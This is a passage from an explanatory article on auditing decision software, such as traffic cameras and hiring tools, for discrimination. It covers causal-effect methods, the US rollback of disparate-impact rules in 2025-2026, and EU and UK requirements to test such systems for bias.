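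But total effects can hide direct discrimination. In the simulation, the human employers penalise liberals heavily, yet the total effect used as the baseline slightly favours liberals. Software classified as a replication could have the same hidden penalty. Software that cuts a discriminatory effect from 10 points to 8 still discriminates, though less than the people it replaced.

The comparison can also make a fair camera look unfair. Suppose belonging to group 1 makes people more likely to speed, so that 6% of group 1 and 3% of group 0 speed. Police who catch one speeder in a hundred, regardless of group, create a gap of 0.03 percentage points. A camera that catches every speeder creates a gap of 3 percentage points. By this method, the camera amplifies the disparity a hundredfold, although neither the police nor the camera treats the groups differently.

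The comparison also does not show what would have happened to one person without the software, because human decision-makers and software could have the same total effect while penalising entirely different individuals. Binkyte and colleagues accept that the method depends on a correct causal diagram and that unrecorded confounders can distort it. They have so far tested it only on simulated data.

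### The American retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its rules under Title VI, which bars racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Commerce Department followed in April 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

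In June, the Department of Transportation (2026) made the change that matters most for traffic cameras. Its rules used to forbid recipients of its funds from using methods or choosing sites for facilities that had a discriminatory effect. They now forbid only intentional discrimination. If a city's cameras are mostly on one racial group's roads, the department will no longer act on the disparity alone.

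In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), the US Supreme Court held that private citizens cannot sue to enforce Title VI rules on disparate impact. State law may still allow such suits. Since 2003, for example, an Illinois civil rights statute has let people sue local governments over methods with a discriminatory effect, and it could cover Chicago's cameras.

Employment law has changed less. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that a disparity should matter only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. Under that standard, employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. However, Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which requested it. Private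 and state-law claims survive, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains.

The retreat makes direct effects more important, since an unexplained disparity now counts for less. An audit can also help with the disparate-impact claims that remain. The Office of Legal Counsel insists that claimants show that a specific practice caused the disparity, rather than an outside factor or another of the employer's practices. Claimants can do this by dividing the disparity into effects and testing each stage separately. But a direct effect in software doesn't prove that anyone intended it.

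### Duties to test, and access for auditors

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation about such a system and, if that isn't enough, ask for a technical test. The Act's high-risk categories include some uses in employment, credit and law enforcement, but it isn't clear that they cover a camera that detects phones.

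People affected by a high-risk system can also ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. Binkyte and colleagues warn that this may not help much with discrimination. Claimants must show that the decision significantly affected them, and they may have no reason to suspect bias until they see the explanation. The explanation also does not have to include the technical information an auditor would use. The EU withdrew a proposed directive that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

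Chockler and Halpern would give the regulator more useful access. The company would list the system's inputs, explain how it computes them, and let the regulator submit cases and see the decisions. The list is necessary because a paired test can miss a proxy. For example, if a bank's software infers from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates, changing the applicant's recorded religion leaves the holidays unchanged, so the test won't detect their effect on the decision.

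Public authorities in Britain already have a duty that can require them to test software for bias. In Bridges (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its duty to consider equality because it had never properly checked whether the facial recognition software it used in public places was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. The supplier wanted to keep its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. Queensland's transport department has also cited its supplier's commercial interests as a reason for withholding information about its cameras, though an English ruling doesn't bind the department.
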